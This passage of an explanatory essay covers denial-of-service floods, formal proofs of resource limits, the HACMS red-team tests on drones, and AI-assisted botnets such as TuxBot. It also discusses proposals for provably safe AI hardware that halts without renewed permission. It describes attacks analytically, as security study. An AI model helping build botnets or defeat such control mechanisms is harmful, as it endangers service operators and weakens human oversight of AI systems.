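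Capacity is still finite, and no theorem about a program can change that. But where a single laptop was once enough for an attack, a proved limit on resource use means the attacker needs control of many machines or the money to rent them. Under overload, the server also refuses some clients instead of crashing and losing everyone's connections, and it can serve everyone again as soon as the load falls.

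### When the server can tell who is asking

A server has to do some work on every request, because it must read a message before rejecting it, but that work can be tiny. Suppose the lookup service shares a secret key with each client and can check a request in 10 microseconds, while a lookup takes 10 milliseconds. An attacker who has no key would need to send 100,000 forged requests a second to keep the processor busy, compared with 100 if the service didn't check them.

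A check of this kind protects only the code that runs after it. The OpenBSD flaw was in the kernel's TCP code, which runs before any application sees the request, so an application password wouldn't have helped. Such a check also doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen a client's key.

A closed system, which no stranger can send anything to, avoids the problem, but it is hard to know that a system is closed. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) recounts how Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage found in 2011 that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. They could do this through a repair shop's diagnostic computer, the Bluetooth connection for hands-free calls, the car's own mobile-phone link (which took an average of 128 calls) or a specially prepared song for the CD player. Fisher and colleagues add that even systems with no network connection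 often get updates by USB stick.

A public service can't require strangers to have a key. In *DDoS-for-Hire and the Evolving Use of AI*, Conrad warns that AI also helps attackers make their traffic look like that of legitimate users. But the only figure Conrad gives for this comes from another company's report, in which simple bot attacks on the travel sector grew from 34 to 52 per cent. Growth in simple attacks suggests more bots rather than better imitation. Attackers may not need to imitate users anyway, since a botnet's valid requests already look legitimate.

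### Whether AI adds load

Attackers could flood services cheaply before they had AI. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* (2026) reports that the Aisuru botnet had issued more than 200,000 attack commands before the authorities disrupted it, and that botnet operators sold access to others. AI would increase flood capacity if it helped attackers hijack more devices or make better use of the ones they already control.

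TuxBot is the clearest case of AI being used to build a botnet. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, analysed it in July 2026. Its developer used a language model to write much of the code, and left the model's reasoning and a safety disclaimer in the source files. About 70 per cent of the software worked. It could flood targets and use an old technique to take over devices, trying 1,496 combinations of user names and passwords. All three of its collections of attacks on known device flaws failed, each for a different reason. One never ran because no other part of the program called it.

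The developer's carelessness may not be a lasting obstacle. Unit 42 repaired several of the broken features with a few prompts to a language model, and thinks the developer probably has a better version.

Others use AI to run botnets. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* studied over 200 logs from a Russian-speaking criminal who used Google's Gemini to move a live botnet to a new control server in six minutes, doing 11 per cent of the work himself. He also used AI to crack passwords, break into online shops and plan telephone fraud.

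Neither case shows that AI has made floods larger. Conrad, who writes for Netscout, which sells protection against floods, argues that AI has widened the pool of attackers, but concedes that no single metric can be attributed to AI alone. Cloudflare stopped 18.2 million network floods in the third quarter of 2026, about three times as many as a year earlier. It linked the growth in small, short attacks to flood-for-hire services and didn't mention AI as a cause. The number of very large floods fell in the same quarter.

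So far, AI has mostly reduced the load an attacker needs. The HTTP/2 Bomb let one home computer do what might otherwise take a botnet. A proved limit on memory removes that advantage, but the older threat of floods would remain. AI could make floods worse by finding flaws in cheap devices, which rarely get updates, but there is little evidence for this.

### The falling cost of the missing proofs

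Proofs of time and memory limits have been too much work for most software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience* estimates that proof effort grows with the square of code size, starting from seL4's 20 person-years for 10,000 lines. At that rate, 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, or 200 if AI made the work ten times as fast. Even if the work were 100 times as fast, about 7,500 person-years would cover only about a million lines, while the Linux kernel has about 40 million.

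The quadratic rule rests on little data and leaves out the effort of writing specifications. The article described speed-ups of 3 to 10 times as most plausible over the next few years. That estimate may already be too cautious, since ten AI agents wrote and proved lean-zip, and AI has written liveness and termination proofs for hundreds of other programs and specifications.

If the rule holds even roughly, dividing a program into parts saves a great deal of work. One program of 100,000 lines takes 2,000 person-years to verify, but ten separate parts of 10,000 lines take 20 each, or 200 in all. This saving requires that a fault in one part can't affect the others, since otherwise the proofs depend on each other. If the parts are separate, a verifier can also leave out the ones that don't matter much.

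### What the HACMS attackers could stop

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested this approach on real aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). It hired a Red Team of professional hackers and gave them each vehicle's source code and documentation, and six weeks to attack it. At the start of the programme, the hackers broke into every vehicle. They connected to a small quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the craft themselves. According to DARPA, Boeing's engineers were confident that their unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird, was immune, but the hackers got into its flight-control computer too.

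The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, mostly in languages that prevent memory errors. They proved that it drops every message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. They also proved a liveness property, that the motor controller eventually acts on every valid message that reaches the craft. The Red Team spent another six weeks on this version and couldn't break in.

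For the next test, the researchers added a second computer running seL4 with two partitions. One held the verified security software, and the other held an ordinary Linux system with a camera application, both unverified. The Red Team got full administrator access to the Linux partition, as if an attack on it had already succeeded. They attacked during flight and destroyed the camera application, but they couldn't get out of their partition or disrupt the quadcopter.

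In February 2017 the Little Bird flew a similar test with a human safety pilot on board. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes attacks from rogue camera software and from a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins, which led the team, accepted that hackers might still interrupt the camera through the unprotected Wi-Fi link, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). The team had made flying independent of the camera instead of trying to keep the camera available under attack. This removed a dependency between users of the kind Gligor blamed for denial of service.

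The tests are strong evidence that a fault inside one component need not spread, but they don't cover floods from outside, because the quadcopter's designers put radio jamming and flooding of the link to the ground station out of scope. The liveness theorem also covers only messages that arrive. The software did include a module to detect a flood of messages and respond in a way that suits the mission. The Red Team consisted of people who had six weeks, whereas AI agents can now search for flaws for much longer and more cheaply. They would probably concentrate on what the proofs left out, such as the hardware, which HACMS assumed to be correct.

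### Losing service and losing control

For most services, an outage does less harm than a takeover. If the lookup service crashes, its operator restarts it and the table is unchanged. If attackers gain control, they can copy the table, which nobody can undo, or change a few numbers, which may go unnoticed for years. A proof that replaces possible takeovers with possible outages is therefore usually a large improvement.

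When people depend on a machine from one second to the next, an outage can be as bad as a takeover. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter drove it on a highway. They changed the air conditioning, radio and wipers, but the danger came when they disabled the transmission and the car slowed to a crawl. The manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An aircraft is even more vulnerable, because it can't stop safely in mid-air while its flight-control software restarts.

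Hospitals and power grids lie somewhere in between, because they can often fall back on manual work. The WannaCry worm locked computers across England's health service in May 2017, and the service lost an estimated 19,000 appointments. In December 2015 attackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian power companies, cutting off about 225,000 customers, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the failure. Engineers restored power within hours by closing the breakers by hand. Both outages began when computers were taken over, which proofs of correctness and isolation can help prevent, so these proofs can prevent some serious outages even if they don't cover availability.

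Restricting who can control a system can also make it less available. Fisher and colleagues suspect that the quadcopter's makers cared more about ensuring that someone could always control it than about keeping strangers out. The rebuilt version ignores anyone without valid credentials, so an operator who loses the key can no longer command it. That may be acceptable for a vehicle that can finish its flight plan alone, but with a hospital's drug cabinet, locking out the right person could be worse than letting in the wrong one.

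### Advocates and sceptics of proofs

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that people should run powerful AI systems only with software and hardware that carry proofs that they meet human requirements. AI would write the proofs, and a small, simple program would check them. The appeal is that no attacker, however intelligent, can do what is mathematically impossible. Their examples include hardware that works only in a certain place, or that stops unless someone keeps renewing its permission. Both designs treat stopping as the safe outcome, which makes sense for an AI system that people may need to shut down. But an attacker who can block the renewal messages can also shut the system down.

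In 2024 David Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors, including Tegmark and Omohundro, described a more general scheme. It combines a model of the world, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification or puts a bound on the risk. The specification could require a service to answer within 100 milliseconds, but the model would then have to include a limit on attackers' traffic, and the guarantee would not hold against a botnet that exceeded that limit.

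Proofs could rule out most software vulnerabilities without preventing most attacks. Errors in memory use, which proofs can exclude, account for about 70 per cent of vulnerabilities, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience*. But most denial-of-service floods don't need a flaw in the software they hit, and Conrad cites a finding by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, that denial of service made up 77 per cent of the incidents reported in the EU. That figure doesn't measure the damage the attacks did.

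Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that people mostly lack the models and measurements needed to extend proofs to real threats. The objection is weak for the OpenBSD flaw, because the crash follows from the program's text on any processor that subtracts correctly. It is much stronger for floods. There, whether a proved service stays up depends on how many devices an attacker has hijacked, which nobody can work out from the service's code.
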